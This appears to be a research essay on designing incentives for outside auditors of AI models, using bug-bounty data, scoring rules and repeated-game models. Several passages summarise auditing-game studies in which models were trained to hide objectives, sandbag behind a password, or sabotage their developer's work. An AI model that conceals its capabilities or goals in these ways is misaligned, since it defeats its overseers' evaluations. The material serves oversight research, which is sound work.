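Machine-learning researchers have designed schemes that use access to a model as the only reward. *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) considers several organizations that train a model together, such as companies developing self-driving cars. A company working alone would collect data until one more data point cost more than the resulting improvement was worth. If every company instead received the model trained on everyone's data, the company with the lowest costs would collect no more than it would have alone, and the others would free-ride by collecting none.

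The authors' solution is to make the quality of the model each company receives depend on how much data it contributes:

1. The organizer publishes a rule that links each company's contribution to the accuracy of the model it will get back.
2. Each company decides how much data to collect and sends it in.
3. A company that sends no more than it would have collected alone gets a model only as good as its own data could produce.
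4. Above that amount, each extra data point earns an improvement worth slightly more than the data point cost.
5. A company that reaches an upper threshold gets the full model, trained on everyone's data.

The organizer can make the weaker versions by training on part of the data or adding noise. In theory it never needs to do so, because every company finds it worthwhile to reach the upper threshold. In a worked example with identical companies, a company that would have collected 1,000 data points alone collects at least 1,500 if three or more take part, and close to 3,000 in a very large group, where the contribution stops growing because accuracy has a ceiling. The companies end up no better off than if they had worked alone, since the extra data costs them as much as the improvement in the model is worth.

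Bornstein, Bedi and colleagues (2023) combine model access with payments in *Towards Realistic Mechanisms That Incentivize Federated Participation and Contribution*. Participants that contribute more data than they would have used alone get a more accurate model and a payment for each extra data point. The organizer funds these payments from its own gains. The two rewards work together, as in the model of prizes and bonuses.

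Both schemes work because the organizer can measure the contribution. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that all data points are equally valuable, so the organizer only has to count them. An auditor that searches for three weeks and finds nothing has nothing comparable to count. Giving an auditor shallow access also makes it worse at searching, while a company given a weak model can still collect data as well as before.

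Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, point out that rewarding people for the quantity of data they contribute invites them to invent it. Their method compares each contribution with everyone else's, so that each contributor does best by being honest as long as the others are. In their experiments, submissions padded with synthetic text or images scored worse than genuine ones. Filter, Möller and Özçep (2024), in *Mechanisms for Data Sharing in Collaborative Causal Inference*, similarly use the estimate from everyone's pooled data as a benchmark when nobody knows the true answer.

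As with repeat audits, comparison works poorly for a search that usually finds nothing. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that contributors can raise their rewards under some existing schemes by submitting the same data twice, or by discarding data that does not suit a test they have already seen. The organizer should therefore value data with a test set that contributors cannot see. This idea is more promising for audits than comparison, since a planted flaw could serve as the hidden test.

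### Invitation-only bug bounties

Frontier developers already give some auditors deeper access than others. But under Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels, the depth of access depends on how much confidence readers want from an audit, regardless of the auditor's record. Software companies come closer to basing access on a researcher's record with private bug bounties, which are open only to invited researchers.

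According to HackerOne's *Invitations*, researchers on the bug-bounty platform need an established reputation, no conduct violations and a score of at least zero for "signal", a measure of the quality of past reports, to be invited to a program. HackerOne then estimates who is likely to find flaws in that program and sends invitations until it receives enough valid reports. Bugcrowd, a rival platform, reserves invitations for people whose submissions were valid at least half the time over the previous 90 days, according to its *We are consistently asked "How Do I Earn Private Program Invitations?"*.

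Public bug bounty programs can also limit access based on a researcher's track record. HackerOne's *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements* describes a system that gives researchers with low scores a few trial reports, then raises or lowers that number as their performance changes. Newcomers can therefore earn more access, which would be harder for an AI auditor that needed deep access to find anything at all.

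In July, GitHub (2026) announced a permanent invitation-only tier with fixed entry requirements. A researcher needs enough findings at any one level of severity.

| Severity | Findings needed to qualify | Public payout | Invitation-only payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | 4 | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | 2 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | 1 | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

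Invited researchers also get faster responses and work more closely with GitHub's engineers, but much of the reward is plainly money.

Reports to private (invitation-only) programs are better on average. In Bugcrowd's data from 2013 to 2015, companies rejected 35% of submissions to public programs as invalid and 26% of those to private ones, according to SecurityWeek's *Invitation-Only Bug Bounty Programs Becoming More Popular*. *Platform Openness* (Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer, 2025) analyzes more than 480,000 Bugcrowd submissions from 2012 to 2021 and finds that the odds of a submission revealing a new vulnerability were 1.8 times as high in private programs as in public ones.

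This does not show that invitations make people work harder, because the companies invited researchers who were already good. When researchers first submitted to a private program, they had already found 97 unique vulnerabilities on average, compared with 11 for those entering a public one. To measure the effect on effort, someone would have to compare similar researchers with and without an invitation at stake.

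Restricting access can also leave flaws unfound. Zrahia and colleagues studied 86 private programs that opened to everyone and estimated that each then received reports of about six more new vulnerabilities a week, along with seven more duplicate reports. Most of the surge faded within three or four weeks, but the programs still did better than before. If AI auditing works the same way, an access controller that admits only auditors with good records will miss flaws that a newcomer would have found.

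Bug hunters seem only moderately interested in the status that brings invitations to private programs. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023), five interviewees said that reputation helped them get these invitations, but participants in a separate rating exercise ranked it second to last among the benefits of bug hunting. In *If your bug bounty program is private, why do you have it?* (2018), a researcher who had reported flaws to several private programs complained that participants generally could not discuss their findings or even reveal that a program existed. An AI auditor that wants access so it can publish would find such terms especially unattractive.

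A researcher's good record may also bias how later reports are judged. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) compares human reviewers' decisions on bug reports with those of an AI model. When the model classified a report as invalid, reviewers were more likely to accept it if its author had a high reputation. In one pair of nearly identical reports, the company accepted the better-known researcher's report and fixed the flaw, but marked the other as merely informative. The model may have missed real differences in some cases. Still, if access depends on past findings, such leniency would help established auditors keep it.

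The evidence that money motivates bug hunters is better. In July 2024, Google raised its top bounties by up to 200%. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, found that bug hunters then reported more high-value bugs. The total number of bugs also rose by about 37%, but the study could not establish that the higher rewards caused this increase. Some of the additional high-value bugs came from a few very productive newcomers, but veterans also shifted to more valuable targets.

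## What counts as a good finding, and how it can be checked

The third premise is that someone can check how good an auditor's findings are. If an auditor reports a flaw, another team can usually try to reproduce it, but nobody can reproduce a report of no flaws. An access controller that rewards only verified findings gives an auditor nothing for thoroughly searching a sound model, while one that rewards reports of no flaws also rewards careless auditors. The most promising solution is to plant flaws in some models and see who finds them, though this works only if the planted flaws resemble real ones.

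### Five ways to judge an audit

| Measure | What it rewards | How an auditor could game it | What a null report earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of verified findings | Finding any flaw that others can confirm | Look for easy flaws; split one flaw into several | Nothing, however hard the search |
| Severity of findings | Finding grave flaws | Stage dramatic demonstrations; lobby for high ratings | Nothing |
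| Accuracy of stated probabilities | Knowing how likely a flaw is | Repeat the usual rate of flaws without looking | Something, if the model turns out to be sound |
| Agreement with a second auditor | Reaching the same conclusion | Guess or arrange what the other will report | The reward, if the other auditor also finds nothing |
| Later incidents | Finding flaws that would cause harm | Audit only low-risk models; warn about everything | The reward, until an incident contradicts it |

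Counting verified findings is simple but crude. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 71 people probed generative AI for failures, with and without an AI assistant. The assistant raised the average share of successful probes from 4.0% to 14.2%, but 35 of the 71 had no success either way. Under a simple count, those 35 would all score zero however hard they had tried, and the others' scores would partly reflect their tools.

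Weighting findings by severity discourages auditors from padding their reports with trivial flaws. But someone has to judge severity before any harm has occurred, and the auditor has as much reason to inflate a rating as the developer has to play it down.

Rewarding auditors for agreeing with each other can encourage carelessness. In the running example, one model in five has a serious flaw, which a diligent auditor finds 60% of the time and a careless one 10%. Two careless auditors working independently agree in 96.4% of audits, nearly always because both found nothing. Two diligent auditors agree in only 90.4%, because when a model is flawed, often only one of them finds the flaw. If an auditor's partner is careless, becoming diligent lowers their rate of agreement from 96.4% to 88.4%. If the partner is diligent, it raises the rate, but only from 88.4% to 90.4%.

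Incidents after release come closest to what the public cares about, but they can take years to appear. A lack of incidents may only mean that nobody has misused the model yet, and an incident is weak evidence against the auditor if the developer changed the model after the audit.

Stated probabilities are most useful in null reports, because an auditor that writes only "we found no serious flaw" can hardly be wrong. If the auditor instead puts the chance of a serious flaw at 9%, the access controller can score that estimate once someone learns whether there was one.

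### Many shallow flaws or one grave one

Rewarding an auditor on a measure that covers only part of the job draws effort away from the rest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains this with a model in which a worker divides attention among several tasks and the burden of working depends only on the total. Paying more for one task therefore pulls attention from the others. One example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. The model supports their concern. When important tasks are hard to measure, a fixed wage can be better than any reward for the measurable ones.

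An auditor has a similar choice between a broad search and a deep one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a broad search finds 20 shallow flaws, such as prompts that make the model rude, and also a grave flaw in 2% of audits. A deep search finds no shallow flaws but finds a grave one in 12% of audits. If every verified finding brings the same reward, the broad search brings more than 150 times as much on average. To make the deep search equally attractive, the reward for a grave finding would have to be 200 times that for a shallow one, because the auditor gives up 20 shallow findings to raise the chance of a grave one by 10 percentage points.

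GitHub's public bounties pay 40 times as much for a critical flaw as for a low-severity one. That ratio may suit software, but in this example it would lead an AI auditor to choose the broad search.

Even if a grave finding earns full access, each shallow finding can earn at most half a percent of full access. The access controller would have to offer very little for shallow flaws, even though some are well worth fixing.

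Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that an employer give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the other tasks to another worker. A bug bounty could cover the shallow flaws while an auditor searched for grave ones. Shallow flaws would then no longer distract the auditor, but the access controller would still need a way to tell whether the auditor's search was thorough.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that employers should restrict outside activities most when the work itself is hard to measure. This is a reason not to let auditors use their weeks inside a developer for their own publishable research. Although some of that research would help the audit, the two would sometimes compete for the auditors' time.

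Auditors can also work to raise their score without finding anything new. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (2020) calls this "window dressing" and shows that a rater may do better to withhold some information if this discourages window dressing more than it discourages useful work. For example, an access controller might publish only broad grades, so that splitting one flaw into five reports would rarely change an auditor's grade.

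### Planting flaws

With a seeded flaw, the access controller knows the right answer in advance. Someone with access to training makes a flawed copy of the model, and the auditor tests the copy without knowing what the flaw is or whether there is one.

In the running example, the detection gap D = q(p1 − p0) is small mainly because few models have a serious flaw (q = 0.2). If every audited model had a seeded flaw, q would be 1, and D would rise from 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The reward needed to cover $300,000 of effort would then fall from $3 million to $600,000. All these figures are invented.

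The expected cost would still be $360,000, because a diligent auditor would collect the smaller reward 60% of the time instead of 12%. Seeding therefore saves a developer little if it pays in cash. It matters much more when the reward is access, because an auditor might value access at $600,000 but not at $3 million.

Null reports also become more informative. If an auditor seemed equally likely to be diligent or careless beforehand, a null report on a seeded model lowers the chance that the auditor was diligent to 31%, compared with 47% in the original example. One miss is still weak evidence of carelessness, because even a diligent auditor misses 40% of the seeded flaws.

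If auditors knew that every model had a seeded flaw, they would never have reason to write a null report. The access controller could instead seed half the models at random. If one in five of the unseeded models had a natural flaw, q would be 0.6, D would be 0.3 and the necessary reward would be $1 million. The controller would also sometimes have to plant more than one flaw in a model, so that auditors did not stop at the first.

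These figures assume that seeded flaws are as hard to find as real ones and that auditors cannot recognize them as planted. If a seeded flaw were so easy that careless auditors found it 80% of the time and diligent ones 95%, D would be only 0.15 and the reward would have to be $2 million. If auditors could recognize planted flaws, they could earn the reward by looking for signs of planting instead of searching for real flaws.

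### Auditing games

Researchers have tested auditors on models with planted flaws, in experiments they call auditing games. They mainly wanted to compare auditing methods, so the results show how often auditors find the flaws but not how auditors respond to rewards.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the way training rewarded its answers, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective.

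People who have learned the answer cannot play again, so researchers have since used AI agents as auditors. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent solved the same game in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and in 42% when the researchers ran many agents and pooled their findings. Success depended on tools for examining the model's internal activity and searching its training data. Simple methods that relied only on outputs failed to uncover the objective in Anthropic's open replication of the model.

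*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a harder game run by Britain's AI Security Institute and its partners. A model sandbags when it conceals what it can do. One team prepared five models, two of which did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign but had odd habits that might raise suspicion, such as overusing double negatives. To win, a second team of three or four people had to put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for each sandbagging model and 50% or less for each benign one, and give clear evidence for its accusations.

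In the first phase, the auditing team had 160 person-hours. It could question the five models, read transcripts and examine internal activity, but it could not train them. It classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labelling all three benign models as sandbaggers.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, and the team found the sandbagger it had missed. But the training also improved some benign models, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

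The team worked for a long time and still did badly, so a larger reward might not have helped much, which is a problem for any incentive scheme. The technique that helped most requires access to training, and the AI Security Institute points out that outside testers do not always have this access. An access controller that withholds it may be asking auditors to find flaws that no amount of effort would reveal.

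Effort clearly mattered in an easier game at Anthropic. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, along with scores and a summary for each model. These exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A human auditor then read some of the highest-scoring transcripts and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

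An auditor that relied on the automated summaries would therefore have found one of the three saboteurs, while one that read the transcripts found all three. But this result comes from only one auditor and three saboteurs, and the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

How researchers plant a flaw greatly affects how hard it is to find. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught some models the behavior through documents describing it and others through example conversations, then used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior.

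Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviors. Overall, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. An access controller that compared auditors on flaws planted in different ways could easily mistake an easier test for better work.

Planting a behavior in a model can also leave traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared the internal activity of 33 models given extra training with that of the original models. Even on unrelated text, the differences revealed what the extra training had been about. The researchers recommend mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible, provided the model still learns the planted behavior.

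An access controller could also withhold the unaltered model from auditors. This would protect the test but make the audit worse, because comparing versions is a useful way to find real flaws.

Some planted flaws are easy to find simply because the model's outputs mention them. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent tried to identify biases that researchers had planted in clinical models. The more often a model's outputs stated its bias, the more often the agent found it from the outputs alone (a correlation of 0.79).

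Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models did not need to reason about doing so, and auditors could not catch them by reading their reasoning. A natural sandbagger might reveal itself in its reasoning, or it might adapt and be harder to detect than the planted ones.

Access controllers could partly deal with this by testing seeded models before using them. They could run AI agents with small and large budgets on each model and keep only the flaws that the agents with large budgets found much more often. But this would show only that more effort makes the planted flaws more likely to be found. To check whether the planted flaws resemble natural ones, access controllers would need a collection of natural flaws, including ones that auditors at first missed.

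### Rewarding catches or penalizing misses

Without seeding, an access controller can reward auditors for the flaws they catch or penalize them for the ones they miss. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) compare the two in *Both Eyes Open*, using a model where governments license private regulators to check AI companies. A "bounty incentive" pays a regulator for each unsafe company it catches. A "vigilant incentive" pays every regulator but takes the money back from those that fail to catch an unsafe company.

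Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good detection. The companies see its choice before deciding how safe to be. In the main example, good detection costs 1 and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time. Poor detection costs nothing and never catches one. The government's payment is 1.2. The regulator's average payoffs are as follows.

| Companies' behavior | Bounty, good detection | Bounty, poor detection | Vigilant, good detection | Vigilant, poor detection |
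|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if detection is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most. Under the bounty, a regulator that becomes good enough to deter unsafe behavior has nobody left to catch, so it loses its investment. It does better to stop investing, and the companies then become unsafe again. A larger bounty would not help. Under the vigilant incentive, a good regulator keeps its payment, while a poor one loses it by letting unsafe companies through.

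The vigilant incentive has weaknesses too. If companies are safe whatever the regulator does, a regulator with poor detection earns more than one with good detection. If they are always unsafe, a payment of 1.2 is too small to make good detection worthwhile, because even a good regulator often misses an unsafe company and loses the payment.

The difference also depends on companies responding to the quality of the audit. In the running example they do not, and a careless auditor misses a flaw in 18% of audits and a diligent one in 8%. The gap is again 0.1, so the penalty for a miss must be $3 million, the same as the bounty. Like bounties, penalties give auditors less incentive to be diligent as flaws become rarer.

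Now suppose that a developer expecting a diligent audit takes more care, so that only 2% of its models are flawed instead of 20% (also an invented figure). The diligent auditor then finds a flaw in 1.2% of audits and the careless auditor in 2%, so any bounty rewards the careless auditor more. But the diligent auditor misses a flaw in only 0.8% of audits, compared with 18% for the careless one, so a penalty of about $1.74 million is enough. Developers may not respond this strongly, since many flaws are accidents that extra care would not prevent.

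*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar problem when one AI model checks another's answers. Stronger penalties deter bad answers, which leaves the checker with less to catch. Suppose the checker gains 10 points for catching a bad answer, loses 1 for each check and loses another 2 for a false alarm. Checking is then worthwhile only while fewer than 75% of answers are good. The researchers therefore adjust the rewards as the models' behavior changes. An access controller could adjust auditors' rewards in the same way, but those rewards could not be worth more than full access.

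Contingent access suits a vigilant incentive because an auditor that already has access can lose it. The auditor could keep its access after a null report unless someone later found a serious flaw that it should have caught. Bova and colleagues assign the job of finding missed flaws to the government and warn that it must keep a strong monitoring capacity of its own. If only half of all misses were discovered, the $1.74 million penalty would have to double.

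### Scoring probabilities when the reward has a limit

An access controller that asks auditors for probabilities needs a scoring rule, which sets the reward based on the stated probability and what turns out to be true. A rule is "proper" if auditors do best on average by stating what they believe. When rewards are limited, some proper rules motivate effort much better than others. With unlimited money, many of them could work, because the access controller could keep increasing the rewards.

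*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) looks for the proper scoring rule that gives someone the most to gain from investigating rather than just reporting the prior (the probability everyone starts with). Under the best rule, a graph of the expected reward against the auditor's belief is V-shaped, with its lowest point at the prior. An auditor that has learned nothing therefore has the lowest expected reward, and evidence in either direction raises it.

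The V shape follows from two constraints. A proper rule's graph can only bend upward, and the limit on rewards restricts its total bend. A V bends only at the prior, so even a small change in belief earns more. A smooth curve is nearly flat around its lowest point, so small changes there earn almost nothing.

In the running example, the prior is 20% and the rule amounts to a bet:

- An auditor that puts the chance of a flaw above 20% gets the full reward if there is one and nothing otherwise.
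- An auditor that puts it below 20% gets a quarter of the full reward if there is no flaw and nothing otherwise.

An auditor that has learned nothing expects 20% of the full reward from either bet, so guessing gains it nothing. A careless auditor expects 22% and a diligent one 32%. The difference is 10%, so the full reward must be $3 million, the same as the bounty. The expected cost is $960,000 instead of $360,000 because auditors are also paid for correct null reports. In return, auditors earn something from most audits and have a reason to report suspicions they cannot yet prove.

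The commonly used quadratic rule, which deducts the square of the error from the maximum reward, would need a limit of about $4 million here. It does much worse than the V-shaped rule when an audit changes beliefs only slightly. If the prior is 50% and a full audit moves the auditor to 45% or 55%, the work is worth 5% of the maximum reward under the V-shaped rule and 0.25% under the quadratic rule.

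Most audits cover several questions, such as whether a model can help with hacking and whether it deceives its users. Averaging the scores for these questions can greatly weaken the incentive. Li and colleagues show that it can be much better to let the forecaster work on every question and then choose which one is scored. But their model treats the work as a single decision, and a real auditor might investigate only the question it planned to choose.

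In *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort*, Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2022) let the agent choose which tasks to work on. They find that one of two simple rules always comes reasonably close to the best. One rule adds up the scores for each task, up to the maximum reward. The other gives the full reward for passing a threshold and nothing below it.

Their cheapest rule for a single task also pays an auditor for honestly answering "don't know". Suppose, using invented figures, that an access controller plants a flaw in half its models, and that $300,000 of work has a 60% chance of revealing whether a model is flawed and otherwise reveals nothing. Under the rule, the auditor earns $1 million for a correct answer, $500,000 for "don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. Guessing also earns $500,000 on average, so an auditor whose search was inconclusive gains nothing by reporting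 that the model is clean.

All these rules require the access controller to learn the truth eventually. It knows the truth about flaws it planted, but when an auditor reports no flaws in a model without planted ones, the controller may never learn whether that model was sound.

### Inspecting the work

An access controller can avoid some of these problems by checking the work itself. *Contracts with Inspections* (Ezra, Leonardi and Russo, 2024) studies an employer that inspects an agent's work at random and withholds payment if the agent has not done the agreed work. In one example, the best work costs the agent 0.35, and without inspections the employer must pay 0.5 to get it. If the employer inspects with probability 3/7, a payment of 0.35 is enough, and the employer is better off even after paying for the inspections.

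The back-checks in Gujarat repeated the measurement, but an inspector of AI audits could examine the auditor's logs instead. The inspector could check whether the auditor had rerun suspicious tests under other identities or had opened the transcripts with the highest scores, which was how the human auditor at Anthropic found two of the saboteurs. Suppose access is worth $600,000 and diligence costs $300,000 (invented figures). If inspections exposed a careless auditor half the time and never wrongly accused a diligent one, a careless auditor would expect to lose $300,000 worth of access, enough to offset what it saved on effort. This would hold however rare flaws were, and a diligent auditor that found none would keep its access.

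An auditor that knows the inspector checks whether transcripts were opened can open every one without reading any. The inspector could ask the auditor to explain a few transcripts chosen at random, but the inspector would then have to read those carefully too.

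## When contingent access is enough for full effort

The argument's fourth premise is that the access an auditor could gain or lose is worth enough to outweigh the burden of effort. This is hard to achieve in a single audit, because serious flaws are rare and an access controller can offer nothing beyond full access. It is much easier if the auditor expects many more audits and could lose them all through careless work. But under the same threat, some diligent auditors lose their access through bad luck, and an access controller with few competent auditors to choose from might not carry out the threat.

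### A single audit

If a verified finding earns access worth V, an auditor with only one audit to do works hard only if

**D × V ≥ c.**

This is the earlier condition for a cash reward, with V in place of R. In the running example, the detection gap D is 0.1 and the cost of effort c is an invented $300,000, so V must be at least $3 million. A client whose bounty was too small could raise it, but if full access is worth only $2 million to the auditor, the access controller cannot make it worth more. The controller would have to make up the difference in cash or seed flaws in half the models, which would lower the required V to $1 million.

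Jewitt, Kadan and Swinkels (2008), in *Moral hazard with bounded payments*, show that an employer constrained by a cap pays the full capped amount over some range of outcomes. An access controller in that position would grant full access for a range of good results instead of saving it for the very best. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Bounded Contracts Learnable and Approximately Optimal?*, show that when an employer never pays more than its best possible outcome is worth, its best contract in some cases earns only a tiny fraction of what the employer could earn without that limit.

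### How long an auditor keeps searching

In practice an auditor does not choose once between diligence and carelessness. It decides every week whether to go on, and each week without a finding makes a flaw seem less likely. Li and Libgober (2023), in *Implementing Evidence Acquisition*, study an expert in this position. The employer sees neither the expert's effort nor what the expert finds, but it eventually learns the truth and can reward a correct report up to a fixed limit. In their simplest case, the expert can find conclusive evidence only if there is something to find. The expert then stops searching once the chance that there is something to find falls to

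cost of searching ÷ (rate of discovery × reward for a correct positive report).

An auditor gains from another week of work only if the model has a flaw and the auditor finds it that week. A reward for correctly reporting a sound model does not change the decision to keep working. If the model is sound, the auditor collects that reward whether it stops now or later, and if the model is flawed, stopping before finding the flaw earns nothing.

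Suppose, with invented figures, that full effort means 12 weeks of searching at $25,000 a week. As before, one model in five is flawed, and 12 weeks of work find an existing flaw 60% of the time, or about 7.4% for each week. Ignoring flaws that a careless auditor finds by luck, the length of the search depends on the value of access as follows.

| Value of access | Weeks of searching | Chance of finding an existing flaw |
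|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million | 0 | 0% |
| $2 million | 3 | 20% |
| $3 million | 9 | 50% |
| $3.5 million | 12 | 60% |

An auditor that values full access at $2 million would therefore stop after a quarter of the work. Work in the last weeks is the hardest to motivate because it costs as much as work in the early weeks and is less likely to earn the auditor access.

Li and Libgober show that raising the reward late in the search fails to sustain effort in their simplest case, because the expert would do nothing until the reward rose and then claim to have found something. An auditor that needs a verified finding could not invent one, but it could hold back an early discovery until the reward went up. When the evidence is conclusive, a single report with fixed rewards induces as much effort as any elaborate scheme. Rewards that fall over time can do better in some cases where the evidence is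 imprecise and could point either way.

An auditor that is already fairly sure of the answer is also hard to motivate. In one of Li and Libgober's examples, searching lowers the expert's payoff by 0.2 per unit of time, evidence arrives at a rate of 1, and a correct report raises the payoff by 1. The expert works only if the initial chance of a flaw is between 20% and about 66%. Above that range, the expert does better by reporting a flaw without looking for one. A smaller reward for reporting flaws would extend the range somewhat.

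### Repeated audits

An auditor that expects to do many audits has more to lose. Suppose access is worth v to it in each round, and diligent work takes c more effort than careless work, measured in the same units. After each round, the access controller reviews the auditor. A careless auditor fails the review with probability d and a diligent one with probability ε. An auditor that fails loses its access permanently and gets nothing afterwards. The auditor weights the next round by δ, which is below 1 because it values the future less than the present and because there might be no next round.

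1. If the auditor is diligent in every round, the total value of its position is W = v − c + δ(1 − ε)W. Solving for W gives W = (v − c) / (1 − δ + δε).
2. If it is careless for one round and diligent afterwards, it saves c now but is more likely to lose its access. Its total is v + δ(1 − d)W.
3. Diligence is at least as good when v − c + δ(1 − ε)W ≥ v + δ(1 − d)W, which simplifies to δ(d − ε)W ≥ c.
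4. Substituting the value of W from step 1 and rearranging gives

**v/c ≥ (1 − δ + δd) / (δ(d − ε)).**

Checking a single careless round is enough, because the auditor faces the same choice every round. If the auditor gains nothing by being careless once, it won't gain by being careless several times either.

The inequality in step 3 has the same form as D × V ≥ c. Effort now raises the chance of keeping access by d − ε, and the stake is the value of all future rounds, δW. With δ = 0.9, d = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, access must be worth about 1.5 times the cost of effort in each round. If effort costs $300,000 (an invented figure), access must be worth about $458,000 a round, far less than the $3 million needed in a single audit. Much of this reduction comes from assuming that the review distinguishes diligent from careless work much better than one search for a rare flaw does. If careless auditors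 fail the review only 20% of the time, the requirement rises to 3.1 times the cost of effort, or about $933,000 a round.

The weight on the next round, δ, also matters. The pilots at OpenAI are short, and an auditor that saw only an even chance of another round would have a δ of at most 0.5. Access would then have to be worth at least 3.75 times the cost of effort, even with the better review. A developer that wants to motivate auditors with future access should therefore make clear early on that it will be available.

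### Mistaken exclusion

An auditor that makes full effort but still fails 10% of reviews lasts ten rounds on average. About 41% of such auditors are mistakenly excluded within five rounds, and only 35% still have access after ten.

How often they happen depends on what counts as failing. The table below applies the condition to several rules from the running example, with δ = 0.9. It assumes that every missed flaw is eventually discovered, and that random inspections of an auditor's logs detect carelessness half the time and never flag a diligent auditor.

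| An auditor loses access if | Careless auditor fails | Diligent auditor fails | Value of access needed per round | Average rounds before a diligent auditor loses access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It writes a null report on an ordinary model | 98% | 88% | 10.9 × c | 1.1 |
| It misses a real flaw | 18% | 8% | 2.9 × c | 12.5 |
| It misses a seeded flaw, with one in every model | 90% | 40% | 2.0 × c | 2.5 |
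| An inspection of its logs exposes careless work | 50% | 0% | 1.2 × c | No limit |

Punishing null reports would not work. Seeded flaws make carelessness much easier to detect, but excluding an auditor for a single miss would soon remove nearly everyone. The access controller could instead review seeded audits in groups of four and exclude only auditors that missed all four flaws. A careless auditor would fail 66% of these reviews and a diligent one under 3%, so a diligent auditor would last about 39 reviews, or 156 audits. Access would need to be worth about 1.9 times the cost of effort. This assumes that the auditor decides how hard to work before the four audits begin, because an auditor that could adjust its effort between audits could relax after finding its first flaw.

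Raising the standard does not always strengthen the incentive. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) studies an agent that examines several candidates and proposes one, which the employer can only accept or reject. Even if the agent's preferences differ completely from the employer's, a simple minimum standard gives the employer, on average, at least half of what it would get by examining the same number of candidates and choosing for itself.

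Suppose every model has many flaws, with severity spread evenly from 0 to 100. A diligent auditor investigates ten of them and a careless one investigates three. If the access controller accepts only a flaw rated 80 or more, the diligent auditor finds one 89% of the time. Counting the other audits as zero, the average severity of accepted flaws is at least 71. If the access controller investigated ten flaws itself and kept the most severe, the average would be 91.

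Kleinberg and Kleinberg's main theorem takes the number of candidates as given, so it assumes the effort that contingent access is meant to produce. They leave open the case where the agent chooses how many to examine and each one takes effort. But the minimum standard can also serve as the review in the repeated model. With the standard at 80, the diligent auditor fails 11% of the time and the careless one 51%, so access must be worth 1.54 times the disutility of effort. With the standard at 70, the careless auditor fails only 34% of the time, but the requirement still falls to 1.44. This is because diligent auditors now fail only 3% of the time and can expect to keep their access for 35 rounds instead of nine, which gives them more to lose by being careless.

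Another way to soften the effect of mistakes is to let excluded auditors return. If exclusion lasted five rounds instead of forever, the requirement in the main example would rise from 1.5 to 1.9 times the cost of effort, but a diligent auditor would have access about two thirds of the time indefinitely.

The penalty can also grow gradually. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) proposes that auditors put up a stake and lose part of it when they vote against the majority verdict. In a simulation of 600 rounds, fully honest auditors increased their stake from 100 to about 189 tokens, while those who were right 80% of the time still reached about 148. If a single mistake had disqualified an auditor, the less accurate group would have lasted five reviews on average. The scheme relies on an honest majority to establish the right answer, and an access controller may not have one.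 Partial cuts also work less well for access than for a deposit, because reduced access makes the next audit worse.

### How employers solve the same problem

The condition for repeated audits is an old one in labor economics. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, asked why wages do not fall until everyone who wants a job has one. They argued that employers pay efficiency wages because they cannot watch workers all the time. A worker does not shirk if

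w ≥ rVᵤ + (r + b + q)e/q.

Here w is the wage, e is the burden of effort, r is the interest rate and Vᵤ is the lifetime value of being unemployed. Workers leave at rate b for reasons unrelated to shirking, and employers catch shirkers at rate q. The two conditions are identical if w is the value of access, e is the burden of diligence, b is ε, q is d − ε, r is (1 − δ)/δ, and an excluded auditor gets nothing.

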